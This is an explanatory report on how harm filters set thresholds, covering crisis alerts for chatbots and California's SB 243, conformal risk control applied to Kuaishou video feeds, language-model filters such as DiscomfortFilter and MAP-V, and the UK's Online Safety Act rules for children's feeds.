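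Human review can stop some wrong alerts before they go out, but it exposes the conversation to a stranger. Shelby Rowe, a suicide-prevention expert, told eWeek that AI lacks the nuance to recognise psychological distress, but that human moderation would raise privacy concerns. One compromise is to have a reviewer read the chat and tell the parent only that there is a serious concern. The Cyberbullying Research Center supports this kind of limit because young people also have a right to privacy, and notes that parents then have to ask their own questions.

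Alerts can also make people hide the thoughts that the monitor is meant to find. Suppose 100,000 people a month tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts, and 500 of them are in immediate danger. Under a new rule, the monitor alerts someone outside the chat. It catches 60% of those in immediate danger, or 300 people, and wrongly reports 3,000 others. Once users learn about the rule, one in five of the people in danger stops mentioning suicide. The monitor then has only 400 people to find and catches 240. The 100 who stopped mentioning suicide no longer receive even a helpline number.

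A higher threshold would reduce the 3,000 wrong reports, but it might not bring back the 100, because they are reacting to the existence of the rule. Elkan's cost rule leaves this loss out, since it counts only the harm from right and wrong decisions about the messages people send. The one in five is invented, and the real share could be close to zero or much higher. An operator could roughly estimate it by introducing alerts in one region first and comparing how often people mention suicidal thoughts there and elsewhere. However, a fall could also mean that fewer people were in distress.

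For suicidal adults, these drawbacks are a reason to prefer help within the chat and contacts the user has chosen in advance. The case for telling a parent is stronger when the user is a child, provided that a trained person reviews the flag first and can choose another contact if the danger seems to come from home. A report to the police about violence needs the strongest evidence, but waiting for a complete plan would miss too many people who never write one down.

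### California's crisis-protocol law

*CA SB243*, a law from the California Legislature, allows a companion chatbot to engage with users only if its operator maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. If a user expresses thoughts of suicide or self-harm, the protocol must provide a notice referring them to a crisis service, such as a suicide hotline. The operator must also publish details of the protocol on its website.

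Operators must remind minors every three hours that they should take a break and that the chatbot isn't human (California Board of Behavioral Sciences, 2026). Individuals can sue for at least $1,000 in damages, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*.

The crisis duty sets no threshold for when an operator must refer a user to help. Two operators could both formally comply even if one shows a helpline at the first mention of hopelessness and the other waits for an explicit statement about suicide. The duty also requires only a referral, not a report to a parent or the police. By OpenAI's account, ChatGPT had given Adam Raine more than 100 such referrals. The duty to prevent harmful content addresses more of what his parents allege, because their main complaint is about what ChatGPT wrote between the referrals.

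It is unclear whether the law covers ChatGPT. The California Legislature's analysis of the bill distinguishes general-use models such as ChatGPT from services such as Replika that companies market as companions. People can confide in either kind, so a distinction based on marketing would leave out many of the conversations that matter. In August 2026, legislators were considering two further bills on children and chatbots, SB 1119 and AB 2023, according to CBS News' *California family pushes for AI chatbot protections after son's death*.

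From 1 July 2027, operators covered by SB 243 must report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. The count alone will be hard to interpret. A rise from 10,000 to 20,000 could mean that more users were in distress, that the monitor detected a larger share of them, or that it flagged more harmless text such as song lyrics. To tell which, the state would also need the number of users and an independent review of two random samples, one of conversations that led to a referral and one of conversations that didn't.

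## Unwanted videos on Kuaishou: a threshold with a statistical guarantee

California's law requires a protocol against harmful content but sets no limit on how much may still get through. The operator of a recommendation feed can choose such a limit first and derive the threshold from it. De Toni, Purificato and colleagues tried this in *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) with data from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform with more than 300 million daily users. They used conformal risk control, which keeps the average share of unwanted videos at or below a chosen level. Google's thresholds for Gemini minimise a weighted average of errors and come with no such guarantee.

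The test was offline, so no Kuaishou user received a filtered feed. The researchers, who work at two Italian institutions and the European Commission's research centre, used public records of what people watched in 2022.

### What counts as unwanted

A video counts as unwanted if the user who saw it pressed "Do not recommend" or "Report", even if it breaks no rule. The same video can be unwanted for one user but not for another. All unwanted videos count equally, whether they show a dull joke or a violent scene.

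The records cover about 27,000 users over one month. The researchers left out the roughly 71% who reported no videos. Of the 7,601 users who remained after further filtering, 60% reported fewer than one in 1,000 of the videos they saw, and 4% reported one in 100 or more.

Watch time is a poor substitute for these reports because people watched reported and unreported videos for similar lengths of time. A ranker that maximises watch time therefore won't learn to avoid unwanted videos. Kuaishou showed about 8% of these users a video they had already reported.

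De Toni and colleagues put a filter before the ranker. The filter scores how acceptable each candidate video is likely to be to a particular user and removes those that score below a threshold, λ (lambda). The ranker then orders the rest by predicted watch time and keeps the top 20. As in Bedrock's grounding check, a high score is good, so raising λ makes the filter stricter.

### From a tolerated average to a threshold

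Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, developed the method for any system with an adjustable level of strictness. The operator first chooses α (alpha), the average harm it will tolerate. It then takes n calibration users, whose reactions it already knows, and measures each one's loss. Here, the loss is the share of videos in the list that the user reports, so the largest possible loss, B, is 1. The operator averages these losses to get R(λ) and picks the least strict λ for which

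(n/(n+1)) × R(λ) + B/(n+1) ≤ α

The second term allows for one more user whose list is as bad as possible. Suppose the operator tolerates an average of 2% unwanted videos, so α is 0.02. With 999 calibration users, the condition is 0.999 × R(λ) + 0.001 ≤ 0.02, so the measured loss must be at most about 1.9%. With 99 users, the second term is ten times as large, so the measured loss must be at most about 1.0%.

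The table applies both limits to a filter with invented losses.

| Filter strictness, λ | Measured loss | Acceptable with 999 users? | Acceptable with 99 users? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.20% | No | No |
| 0.4 | 1.96% | No | No |
| 0.5 | 1.70% | **Yes** | No |
| 0.6 | 1.20% | Yes | No |
| 0.7 | 0.90% | Yes | **Yes** |

The operator with 999 users sets λ at 0.5, while the one with 99 users has to set it at 0.7 and remove more videos because it has less evidence. With 49 users, a setting would meet the condition only if its measured loss were zero. With fewer, no setting meets the condition, and the method uses the strictest filter available.

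To see why this works, suppose one new user joins the calibration users and is equally likely to be any member of the combined group. If the group's average loss at some setting is at most α, the new user's expected loss is also at most α. The operator doesn't know the new user's loss, so it assumes the largest possible loss, which can only make the filter stricter than it would be with full knowledge. If a stricter filter never increases anyone's loss, the new user's expected loss stays within the limit.

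The argument holds only if the new user is *exchangeable* with the calibration users, meaning that the order in which they appear carries no information. A user drawn at random from the same population at the same time meets this condition, but one who arrives after the feed has changed may not.

Under some further conditions, the expected loss is also not far below the target α. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that it is at least α − 2B/(n+1). With 999 users and a target of 2%, it would lie between 1.8% and 2%.

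### What the guarantee leaves open

The guarantee holds on average, not for every user or every threshold that the method produces. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that this average is taken over both the calibration data and the new case. An operator with an unlucky set of calibration users may therefore get a threshold that is too loose for everybody.

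Angelopoulos and colleagues' own tests give an idea of how often this happens. In one, a model outlined growths in images of the gut, and the target was to miss at most 10% of each growth on average. The researchers split their data at random 1,000 times, with 1,000 calibration images each time. The miss rate averaged 9.87% across the splits, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results followed a bell curve, about 45% of the splits exceeded 10%, although some of the variation between splits comes from the limited number of test images. A platform usually sets its threshold from one sample, so it should choose an α somewhat below the level it needs to stay under.

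### Why a stricter filter must never increase the loss

If tightening the filter can raise a user's loss, the guarantee can fail completely. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to B, whatever α the operator chose. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) separates the proof into two steps. First, a loss that never rises as the filter tightens makes the choice of threshold stable when one more user is added to the data. Second, this stability produces the guarantee.

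Refilling a list with unknown videos can break the condition. Suppose a list of 20 contains one video that the user would report, a loss of 5%. If a stricter filter removes a harmless video and the service fills the gap with the next candidate, which the user would also report, the loss rises to 10%.

Leaving the gap empty can also raise the loss, because one unwanted video in 20 is 5%, while one in 19 is 5.3%. De Toni and colleagues write that removing items cannot increase the loss, which is true of the *number* of unwanted videos but not of their share of the list.

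The paper's footnote about the order of the list describes a fix that would also work here. The operator replaces each user's loss at a given λ with the highest loss at that λ or any stricter one. The adjusted loss can't rise as the filter gets stricter, so the guarantee holds again, but the filter may have to be much stricter.

A less cautious version adjusts only the average loss over all users. Suppose one user's loss is 10% at a loose setting and 0% at a strict one, and another user's is the reverse. At the loose setting, adjusting each user's loss gives an average of 10%, while adjusting the average gives 5%. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares the two versions and notes that the less cautious one applies α directly, without the correction for sample size.

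### Filling the gaps with videos already watched

A filter that only removes videos may leave almost nothing to show. In an example from the Kuaishou study, the unwanted video has the highest score among four videos, so the filter removes it only after removing the other three.

De Toni and colleagues therefore keep the list the same length by filling the gaps with videos that the user has already watched and not reported. These replacements add no unwanted videos if the user wouldn't report them on a second viewing either.

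Occasionally, people report a video only when they see it again. This happened with 0.11% of repeated videos, and almost 9% of users did it at least once. The first time, users had watched these videos for half a second on average, and at least three quarters of the videos had no watch time. In many cases, then, users hadn't reported the video earlier because they had skipped it.

The researchers dealt with this by adding a watch-time cut-off, so that a video qualifies as a replacement only if the user watched more than a set share of it the first time. Without a cut-off, the filter missed its targets because users reported some of the replacements. It met them again with cut-offs of 0% (any watch time above zero), 50% and 100%. Watch time can exceed 100% because people sometimes stay on a video after it ends. Higher cut-offs leave fewer videos to choose from, which shortens the lists, and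 they aren't always safer. The share of later reports rose slightly at 50% because few videos remained and some users had reported ones they had watched for a long time.

The published procedure adds the familiar videos to the remaining candidates and ranks them all together, rather than reserving each gap for a familiar video. Another unknown video can therefore fill a gap and raise the loss. This seems to have mattered little on Kuaishou's data, where the filter met its targets, but without the repair in the footnote, the theorem doesn't rule out the problem on other data.

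The method also needs a viewing history. For new users, De Toni and colleagues suggest asking them to pick some suitable videos themselves.

### Fewer unwanted videos and poorer recommendations

The main experiments used 5,657 users, 117,695 videos and more than 3 million views. The researchers set the repeat views aside and split the rest at random into 70% for training, 15% for calibration and 15% for testing. They tried four recommendation models as filters. SiReN and SIGFormer learn from reports as well as positive signals, while LightGCL and GFormer ignore the reports. A separate, simpler model ranked the videos that passed.

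Each target was a percentage reduction from the unfiltered feed. For example, if users would report 0.2% of the videos in an unfiltered list, a 50% reduction means an α of 0.1%. All four filters achieved at least the requested reduction, whether the system removed videos or replaced them.

The researchers measured the quality of the recommendations with recall and nDCG. Recall is the share of the videos relevant to a user that appear in the top 20. nDCG measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how close the order of the list is to the ideal order, with the top places counting most.

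| Result as the target becomes stricter | Removing videos | Replacing them with watched ones |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in unwanted videos | Usually more than requested | At least as much as requested |
| nDCG | Falls sharply | Falls less |
| Recall | Falls | Falls |
| Length of the list | Shrinks, to nothing at a 100% reduction | Stays closer to 20, but can run short |
| Familiar videos | None added | More and more, until they fill the list |

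De Toni and colleagues published the losses in quality as curves, without exact figures. The nDCG results for replacements are also uncertain, because the researchers valued each familiar video by how long people watched it the first time. In the records, people watched unreported videos for an average of 2.7 seconds the first time and 10.5 seconds the second, so the test may undervalue replacements. But people may spend less time on old videos added to fill gaps than on the repeats that Kuaishou happened to show.

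Surprisingly, the two filters that learned from reports had to replace more videos than the others for the same reduction. The researchers think that reports were too rare for these filters to learn much from. The guarantee still held for them, because the method works with any score. Even a filter that scored videos at random could halve the unwanted share by replacing about half of all videos. A more accurate filter can achieve the same reduction while replacing fewer good videos.

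The experiments don't test the guarantee for new users. The researchers split the data by view rather than by user, so the same users appear in the calibration and test data. The results show that a threshold works on other videos watched by the same people in the same month. For new users, the operator has to rely on the theorem and its assumptions.

### Rare reports and changing content

The guarantee limits the rate of reports, but people don't report every video they dislike. Reporting takes several taps, so many users probably skip the video instead. If users report one in ten unwanted videos, a 0.1% limit on reports allows about 1% of videos to be unwanted.

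Some people also watch harmful videos willingly. Someone with an eating disorder may watch clips about extreme fasting to the end and never report one. The method would count those clips as acceptable and could use them as replacements because of their long watch times. It is therefore suited to reducing videos that people object to, but a platform would need a separate monitor for content that is harmful whether or not viewers object.

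Because reports are rare, the calibration sample also has to be large. For an α of 0.1%, 999 users are barely enough, because the allowance for one extra user takes up the entire limit, so the measured loss would have to be zero. With 4,000 users, the measured loss could be up to about 0.075%.

Changes in the feed are another problem. A live service has to calibrate the threshold on past videos and apply it to future ones, which may include a new trend that the filter scores badly. The random split doesn't test for this because it mixes views from the whole month. De Toni and colleagues recommend recalculating the threshold periodically, and *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) adapts the method to data that don't meet the usual assumption.

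The filter also changes the data, because users can't report videos it has removed. Later records therefore contain fewer of the cases needed to check the threshold. An operator could leave a small random sample of lists unfiltered, but the users who received them would see more unwanted videos.

### Repetitive feeds and unequal effects

A follow-up study, *With a Little Help From My Friends* (De Toni, Consonni and colleagues, 2026), describes how the replacements could create a feedback loop. People sometimes press "Not Interested" because a feed has become repetitive. The system would treat those presses as signs of unwanted content, tighten the filter and add more familiar videos, which could lead to more presses. On Kuaishou, only 2.6% of the videos people watched were repeats, so a feed with many replacements would differ greatly from what they were used to. Both studies were offline,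 so neither shows how users would react.

The average can also be acceptable while some users are badly served. Suppose 95% of users report 0.02% of the videos in their filtered lists, and the other 5% report 9.6%. The average is just under 0.5%, which meets a limit of 0.5%, but one user in 20 still finds about two unwanted videos in every list.

The 2025 study found a related imbalance. At some targets, users who reported fewer than one in 1,000 videos got a larger reduction than users who reported at least that many. Frequent reporters seem to have pushed the shared threshold up, so the filter removed more videos from everyone else's lists than those users needed.

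The filter can also treat video makers unequally. In the follow-up, De Toni and colleagues compared two groups of videos that users reported equally often, about 0.2% of the time. At a target reduction of 50%, one group appeared in users' lists almost as often as before, while the other lost nearly 30% of its exposure. The filter had learned to score the groups differently, which a limit on the average number of reports does not prevent.

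A shared threshold is also open to manipulation, because a coordinated group of 1% of users could reduce the quality of everyone else's recommendations by up to 20%. The researchers therefore calculate a separate threshold for each user from that user's own history. In tests with such a group present, personal thresholds raised nDCG by about 0.3 compared with a shared one and cut repeated videos by about 99%. On average, the system removed or replaced only about 1.5 videos per list.

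Personal thresholds, however, need a lot of data about each user. The formula is the same, except that n is now the number of that user's calibration views. The 2025 dataset has roughly 530 views per user, and 15% of them, about 80, are for calibration. The allowance for one more view is then 1/81, or about 1.2%, and the method can't guarantee a lower rate without switching to its strictest setting. Most of these users report less than 0.1% of what they see, so a 1.2% limit would give them no added protection.

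A platform with complete records could do much better. The average user in the original data saw 7,417 videos in a month, and calibrating on all of them would reduce the allowance to about 0.013%. For new users, De Toni and colleagues suggest starting with a preset tolerance, or one taken from similar users, and adjusting it as reports come in. New users could also describe what they don't want to see, if the filter can interpret their descriptions.

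## Language-model agents that filter a recommendation feed

When a user presses "Do not recommend" on a video, Kuaishou learns that the user didn't want it, but not why. The user may dislike the topic, the creator or the tone, and *Shape Your Feed* (2026) argues that such signals are too coarse to distinguish these reasons. A language model placed between the recommender and the screen can use the reason itself. It reads the user's request, stated in ordinary words, along with the recommended items, and changes the list before it appears.

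The model can run inside the platform, as in the design that *Shape Your Feed* describes, or behind a browser extension that intercepts the list before it reaches the user. An extension doesn't need the platform's cooperation, so researchers have used one in most live tests.

### Comparing items in pairs

Oak, Haroon and colleagues (2025), in *Re-ranking Using Large Language Models for Mitigating Exposure to Harmful Content*, prompt a language model to compare recommended items two at a time and pick the more harmful text, answering A, B or NONE. The item it picks gets a point. Without the NONE option, the model would have to pick one of two harmless videos as more harmful, and that video would move down for no reason.

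Suppose a list contains a cake recipe, a gambling advert, a football match and a choking "challenge". The model compares every pair in both orders. The challenge wins all six of its comparisons and gets six points, the advert gets four, and the other two get none. The system then sorts the list from the lowest score to the highest, so the challenge comes last. A list of n items needs n(n − 1) comparisons, or 380 for a list of 20.

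The researchers made their test lists by drawing 20 videos at random from a labelled YouTube collection. The collection's six categories of harm include hate, misinformation, clickbait and content that encourages addiction. The researchers varied the share of harmful videos and had GPT-3.5 Turbo, now an old model, read text about each video. No users took part. The table shows the average position of the first harmful video, converted from published figures that give it as a share of the list.

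| Method | 10% harmful | 30% harmful | 50% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | 6.4 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier | 8.3 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| OpenAI's moderation classifier | 9.3 | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| Language model with examples of harm | 11.7 | 5.4 | 3.2 |
| Perfect order | 19 | 15 | 11 |

A second measure considers the whole list but gives the top places most weight. A harmless item in place i adds 2^(−i) to a total S, which the researchers compare with the best and worst possible orders:

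score = (S − S_worst) / (S_best − S_worst)

If a list of four alternates between harmless and harmful items, starting with a harmless one, S is 0.625. The best order would give 0.75 and the worst 0.1875, so the score is 0.78. In the YouTube lists where half the videos were harmful, the language model raised this score from 0.487 to 0.720, while OpenAI's classifier reached 0.547.

The paper also reports a measure it defines as the share of harmless videos in the first five places, but the figures don't fit that definition. With half the videos harmful, a random order should give about 50%, but the paper reports 74.8%. The figures match the share of harmful videos that fall after the fifth place. On that reading, the language model cut the number of harmful videos in the first five from about 2.5 to 1.4.

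Much of the language model's advantage over the two classifiers probably comes from the harms the researchers chose to test. Perspective scores text for toxicity, so it is unlikely to demote a polite gambling advert. On a hate speech dataset, OpenAI's classifier already scored 0.9999, which left almost no room for improvement. On a set of toxic comments, Perspective beat the language model, although Oak and colleagues suspect that its developers had trained it on the same data. Performance also depends on which language model is used. Llama2-13B did worse than OpenAI's classifier on the YouTube lists with all three prompts the researchers tried. The results support using a language model for harms that existing classifiers don't cover, but not replacing those classifiers everywhere.

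### Demotion or removal

Oak and colleagues prefer demotion to removal because it preserves diverse viewpoints and freedom of expression. Demotion can work almost as well as removal if there is enough other content to show. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested demotion on X during the American election campaign. A language model counted how many of eight hostile or antidemocratic attitudes each political post expressed, and the system demoted posts with at least four. These posts had made up about 11% of participants' feeds. Demotion cut exposure to them by 91.2% compared with the control group, although they reappeared if someone scrolled far enough. Opening the feed took about three seconds longer. After a week, participants felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on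 a 100-degree scale (95% interval 0.15 to 4.06).

Demotion is much less effective when half the list is harmful. Even after re-ranking, the first harmful video in Oak's lists appeared in about third place. Removal would keep that video off the screen if the model detected it, but the service would then need a replacement.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five designs that reordered, replaced or added posts in the feeds of 9,386 Facebook, Reddit and X users. Over six months, the designs together reduced hostility between parties by a tiny amount, and users reported slightly more negative experiences. Only two designs had a statistically significant effect on hostility on their own. One reordered posts and the other added news, so the study doesn't show that replacing posts works better than moving them. It is also weak evidence about filters for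 harmful content, because its designs mainly promoted constructive content.

### When a filter takes a wish too far

If a user asks not to see animals dying, a language model may connect pets with old age and old age with death, and hide a video of a puppy's first walk. This error is called over-association. A lower threshold can produce similar mistakes, but here the model has misinterpreted the request and may hide the video with high confidence.

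*Filtering Discomforting Recommendations with Large Language Models* (Liu, Shao and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool, DiscomfortFilter, that 24 people used for a week on the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu. One woman asked it to hide content about mothers-in-law and daughters-in-law. It also hid a novel she liked, so she added an exception for fiction. Seven participants noticed the tool applying their rules too broadly.

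Participants checked 240 posts the tool had removed and 240 it had kept. In this sample, its precision was 72.1% and it caught 84.4% of unwanted posts. The 84.4% is too high for the whole feed because the sample underrepresents kept posts. On average, the tool removed 124 posts per person, about 89 of them correctly, and kept 969. If 13.3% of the kept posts were unwanted, as in the sample, it missed about 129 unwanted posts per person and caught only 41%.

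### One post through MAP-V

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Transparent and Controllable Recommendation Filtering via Multimodal Multi-Agent Collaboration*, built a successor called MAP-V. It divides the work among several agents, each a language model with its own instructions.

A user whose dog has died writes, "I don't want to see animals dying." The first agent turns this into a draft rule with a precise description, a choice of text, images or both, and a weight. The weight sets that user's threshold for blocking. At −1, the rule blocks anything even slightly relevant, at −0.8 only items with an obvious sign in the title or image, and at −0.4 only close matches. The user can edit the draft before it takes effect.

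The feed then delivers a post titled "Saying goodbye to my fluffy boy", with a photo. A vision model, instructed not to guess, describes the photo as a poodle on a grooming table with fur on the floor. The judge, a separate language model, receives this description along with the title, preview text, tags and the user's rules.

To block the post, the judge must point to words or visible features that match a rule, and it may not rely on what the title implies. Nothing in this post shows a dying animal, so the post stays in the feed. No other agent routinely checks the judge's decision, although the term "multi-agent" might suggest that one does.

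If the judge had blocked the post, the browser extension would have covered it with a semi-transparent mask and shown the reason and an undo button. A dispute agent reads the stored record only if the user appeals. It then proposes a change, such as an exception for grooming, which the user can accept or reject.

The extension runs on the user's device, while the vision model and judge run in the cloud. MAP-V also has smaller local models. If the cloud vision model fails, one of them compares the image directly with the user's rules and blocks the post if the similarity is above 0.30. According to the field study's logs, it handled 212 posts and blocked all of them.

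### What the extra steps achieved

Zhang and colleagues first tested MAP-V on 473 deliberately confusing posts, of which 381 were acceptable and 92 unwanted.

| System | Acceptable posts blocked | Unwanted posts missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 63 | 73 | 23% |
| Text-only language model, as in DiscomfortFilter | 202 | 24 | 25% |
| Text and images, one agent | 324 | 12 | 20% |
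| MAP-V without images | 6 | 79 | 68% |
| Full MAP-V | 52 | 12 | 61% |

Without images, the strict judge rarely blocked a harmless post but missed 86% of the unwanted ones. Requiring explicit evidence has an effect similar to setting a high threshold, and the images supply much of the missing evidence. With images but only one agent, the system blocked 85% of acceptable posts. The test doesn't separate the benefit of dividing the work between agents from the benefit of the strict instructions, so a single model with better instructions might do nearly as well.

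MAP-V still made some mistakes. For example, it blocked a post under a rule against arguments about gender, although the post was complaining about such arguments in discussions of the film *Barbie*. The labels are also uncertain, because the two experts initially agreed on only 79% of the posts.

In a week of ordinary use, 19 participants received 66,603 recommendations, of which MAP-V blocked 5,103. Users appealed 181 of these blocks, and the reported precision of 96.5% counts all the remaining blocks as correct. If users appealed only one in four wrong blocks, the true precision would be about 86%. The reported recall of 72.6% has the same weakness, because it counts an unwanted post as missed only if the user added a filter by hand.

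Participants rated their control over the feed at 6.3 out of 7, compared with about 3.5 for the platforms' own buttons. The study had no control group and didn't report how long each check took, only that the cloud model timed out on 0.32% of posts.

### Checking every candidate or only the final list

Suppose a recommender gathers 500 candidates and shows 20 of them. It receives a million requests a day, and each model call costs $0.0001.

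| Method | Calls per request | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| Check every candidate once | 500 | $50,000 |
| Check the final list once | 20 | $2,000 |
| Check the final list against ten rules separately | 220 | $22,000 |
| Compare the final list in pairs | 380 | $38,000 |
| Compare all candidates in pairs | 249,500 | About $25 million |

The third row follows DiscomfortFilter, which uses one call to analyse an item and one more for each rule. MAP-V's judge instead processes the active rules together.

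Checking only the final list is much cheaper, but every removed item leaves a gap. If the filter blocks a share b of items, it has to check on average

20 / (1 − b)

items to fill the list. That is about 22 if it blocks 10%, and 100 if it blocks 80%. Finding replacements also takes another round of checks while the user waits. The service could check 25 items at once instead. At a 10% block rate, at least 20 would pass about 97% of the time, if the blocks were independent.

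A platform can also do the slow scoring in advance. In one design that Stray and colleagues tested, GPT-4o scored possible replacement posts beforehand, and when the user opened the feed, a small classifier chose which posts to replace. The ranking system had to respond within half a second, although the total delay was usually one to two seconds.

An extension has fewer replacements available because it receives only the items the platform sends. *AgentRecommender* (2026) describes an agent that gets around this by following the platform's "related items" until it has enough suitable ones. The agent receives only the items' names and estimates everything else about them from its own knowledge or a search, so it may judge obscure videos poorly.

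### Why one threshold doesn't suit everyone

On the website Does the Dog Die?, people vote on whether films contain things that others may want to avoid. *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (Kovacs, Chee and colleagues, 2025) combines these votes with 22.9 million film ratings. Its second dataset contains warnings and likes for about 306,000 works of fan fiction.

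The film data include 137 warnings, and for 2,495 films at least 75% of voters said that an animal dies. People sometimes disagree even about what a film contains. For about 4% of the film and warning pairs with votes, neither side reached 75%.

Users disagree more about what they like. Films with blood or gore had slightly lower ratings on average, but individual users split about 57 to 43 over whether they rated such films higher or lower. The paper is inconsistent about which group was larger. The ratings come only from people who watched the films, and someone who can't bear blood may never have rated a violent one, so the ratings measure taste better than distress.

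A single threshold can block too much for one person and too little for another. Suppose a service scores three clips for animal suffering and hides everything above 0.5. A fox rescue scores 0.35, a farewell to an old dog 0.65 and a deer hunt 0.90. The service hides two of the clips from a trainee vet who wants to watch all three, and still shows the fox rescue to someone who wants to avoid them all.

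Personal thresholds would help both users, but not someone who has just lost a dog and wants to avoid only the farewell clip. No threshold on this score can hide that clip, which scores 0.65, while keeping the one that scores 0.90. That user needs a rule based on a clip's subject, which a language model can apply.

### Personal choice and its limits

Kovacs and colleagues argue that platforms shouldn't ban sensitive content outright, but that users should be able to avoid it if they choose. A personal filter lets them do so without removing the content for other viewers. If the filter blocks a post by mistake, only the person who set the rule loses it, and a tool like MAP-V lets them undo the block.

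However, these filters require effort from users. In the MAP-V study, 746 rules led to blocks, about 39 per participant in one week, and more than half of the rules applied only once or twice. Users still took 0.36 manual actions per blocked post, down from 0.59. One DiscomfortFilter user called it "cumbersome" to review all the rules and decide which to activate.

A user's filtering rules can also reveal their illnesses, fears and losses. Liu and colleagues describe a patient who finds health recommendations intrusive and asks not to see content about mental health. If the filter uses a remote model, that request leaves the patient's device. DiscomfortFilter stores its data locally but still uses a remote language model. Both teams hope to run the language models on users' devices, which would reduce this risk if smaller models prove accurate enough.

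Personal filters can't replace limits meant to protect everyone. Like the reports on Kuaishou, they don't catch harmful videos that the user wants to see. If a post urges people to attack someone, hiding it from the victim leaves it visible to possible attackers. Personal rules are best for subjects that are painful to some people and harmless to most. The platform should also keep a minimum level of protection that users can't switch off, as with the workplace assistants. This minimum is even more important for children, and UK law requires platforms to filter what their feeds recommend to children.

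## The UK's rules for children's feeds: filters required by law

Personal filters depend on users knowing what they want to avoid and writing it down. The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 instead makes platforms responsible for filtering what children see. Since 25 July 2025, services that children are likely to use have had a duty to prevent under-18s from encountering the most harmful kinds of content and to protect them from several others. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Act and publishes codes of practice on how to comply.

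Ofcom's *Protection of Children Code of Practice for user-to-user services* applies to services on which users share content with one another, such as TikTok, YouTube and Instagram, even if the company is based abroad. The Code lists recommended measures for meeting the duties that the Act creates. A platform that adopts the measures counts as complying with the corresponding duties. A platform can choose other measures, but must record how they meet the duties and protect free expression and privacy.

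### Exact rules and open thresholds

Under the strictest feed measure, a recommender should exclude all "primary priority content" from children's feeds. This category covers suicide, self-harm, eating disorder and pornographic content. "Priority content" includes abuse, hatred, bullying and serious violence, and the platform can either exclude it or give it "a low degree of prominence". The platform has the same choice for "non-designated" content, harmful material that the Act doesn't name but the platform's own risk assessment has identified.

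Services with more than 7 million monthly UK users and a medium or high risk of at least two kinds of harmful content (not counting bullying) should also let children give negative feedback on recommended items. The item then disappears from that child's feed, and the recommender has to make similar items less likely to appear. None of these measures cover search results, product recommendations or suggestions of accounts to follow.

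| Question | What the Code fixes | What it leaves to the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the filtered feed? | Every UK user whom a highly effective age check hasn't shown to be an adult | The choice of age check |
| What happens to suicide, self-harm, eating disorder and pornographic content? | Exclusion | Nothing |
| What happens to priority and non-designated content? | Exclusion or low prominence | Which of the two, and how low |
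| How strong must the evidence be? | Content only has to be "potentially" harmful | The score that counts as "potentially" |
| How many mistakes can the filter make? | No figure for either kind of error | Both error rates |

Like California's chatbot law, the Code requires platforms to act but sets no numerical threshold, so a platform that excludes every video with a 5% chance of promoting self-harm and one that excludes only those with at least a 60% chance could both claim to follow it. "Low prominence" is just as flexible. A platform could claim to meet it by moving a video from third place to fortieth, but a child who scrolls through 200 videos in an evening would still reach it.

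The measures on harmful content also apply only if a service has a medium or high risk of that kind of content, and each service assesses its own risk. Ofcom has asked some services to revisit their assessments, according to the Molly Rose Foundation's *Risk assessments policy briefing* (2025).

### Videos that nobody has reviewed

A platform can't wait for a moderator's decision before it filters a video. Figueiredo (2025), in *Online platforms can expect focus on algorithms under UK child safety codes*, described the tighter recommender measures as a major change from the draft, because platforms now have to filter more than the content they have already flagged. Under the Code, they should use information reasonably available from running the service, such as tags, users' reports, negative feedback, the uploader's record and signals from any detection technology they use.

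Suppose someone uploads a clip called "My seven-day reset" to the video service from the first example. The title is harmless, but the clip has a fasting tag, moderators have removed two of the uploader's earlier videos for promoting eating disorders, and several viewers have reported this one. The recommender should keep the clip out of children's feeds straight away. If a moderator later decides that it isn't eating disorder content, the measure stops applying and the clip can return to those feeds.

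The harm from a wrong flag depends on how quickly moderators work. If the monitor wrongly holds back 9,000 clips a day and moderators clear each one after a day, about 9,000 harmless clips are missing from children's feeds at any time. If review takes a week, about 63,000 are missing. The feed measures set no deadline for this review. They list appeals by uploaders as a safeguard for the second group of content, but not for the first, which faces more severe action.

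Another weakness of using available information is that a platform with a weak classifier can follow the measure more easily, because it identifies fewer suspicious videos to exclude. The Molly Rose Foundation, a charity named after a 14-year-old who died after viewing suicide material on social media, objected to the 2024 draft because platforms would only have to act on what their own poor moderation could detect. The final Code covers suspected content, but it still doesn't recommend any particular detection technology for the feed.

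### Why the filter needs to know a user's age

Age checks let a platform use one threshold for children and another for adults. In an invented example, wrongly removing a clip does 1 unit of harm to anyone, while showing a clip that promotes eating disorders does 99 units of harm to a child and 4 to an adult. Elkan's cost rule gives a threshold of 0.01 for the child and 0.20 for the adult. A clip with a 10% chance of being harmful would disappear from the child's feed but stay in the adult's.

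If the platform knows only that a user has a 10% chance of being a child, a miss does 13.5 units of harm on average, and the rule gives a threshold of about 0.07. The Code instead requires the platform to protect the user as a child until a highly effective age check shows otherwise, which here means a threshold of 0.01. A platform without such checks has to filter everyone's feed as if they were children, but medium- or high-risk services that allow the harmful content in question have to check ages.

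Age checks also have a threshold. The Code describes a two-stage method in which the platform asks for further proof from anyone who looks younger than a "challenge age". Suppose a face scan estimates ages with errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of three years. If the platform accepts anyone who looks 18 or older, about 37% of 17-year-olds pass as adults. With a challenge age of 25, only about 0.4% pass the first stage, but the platform also asks 84% of 22-year-olds for more proof.

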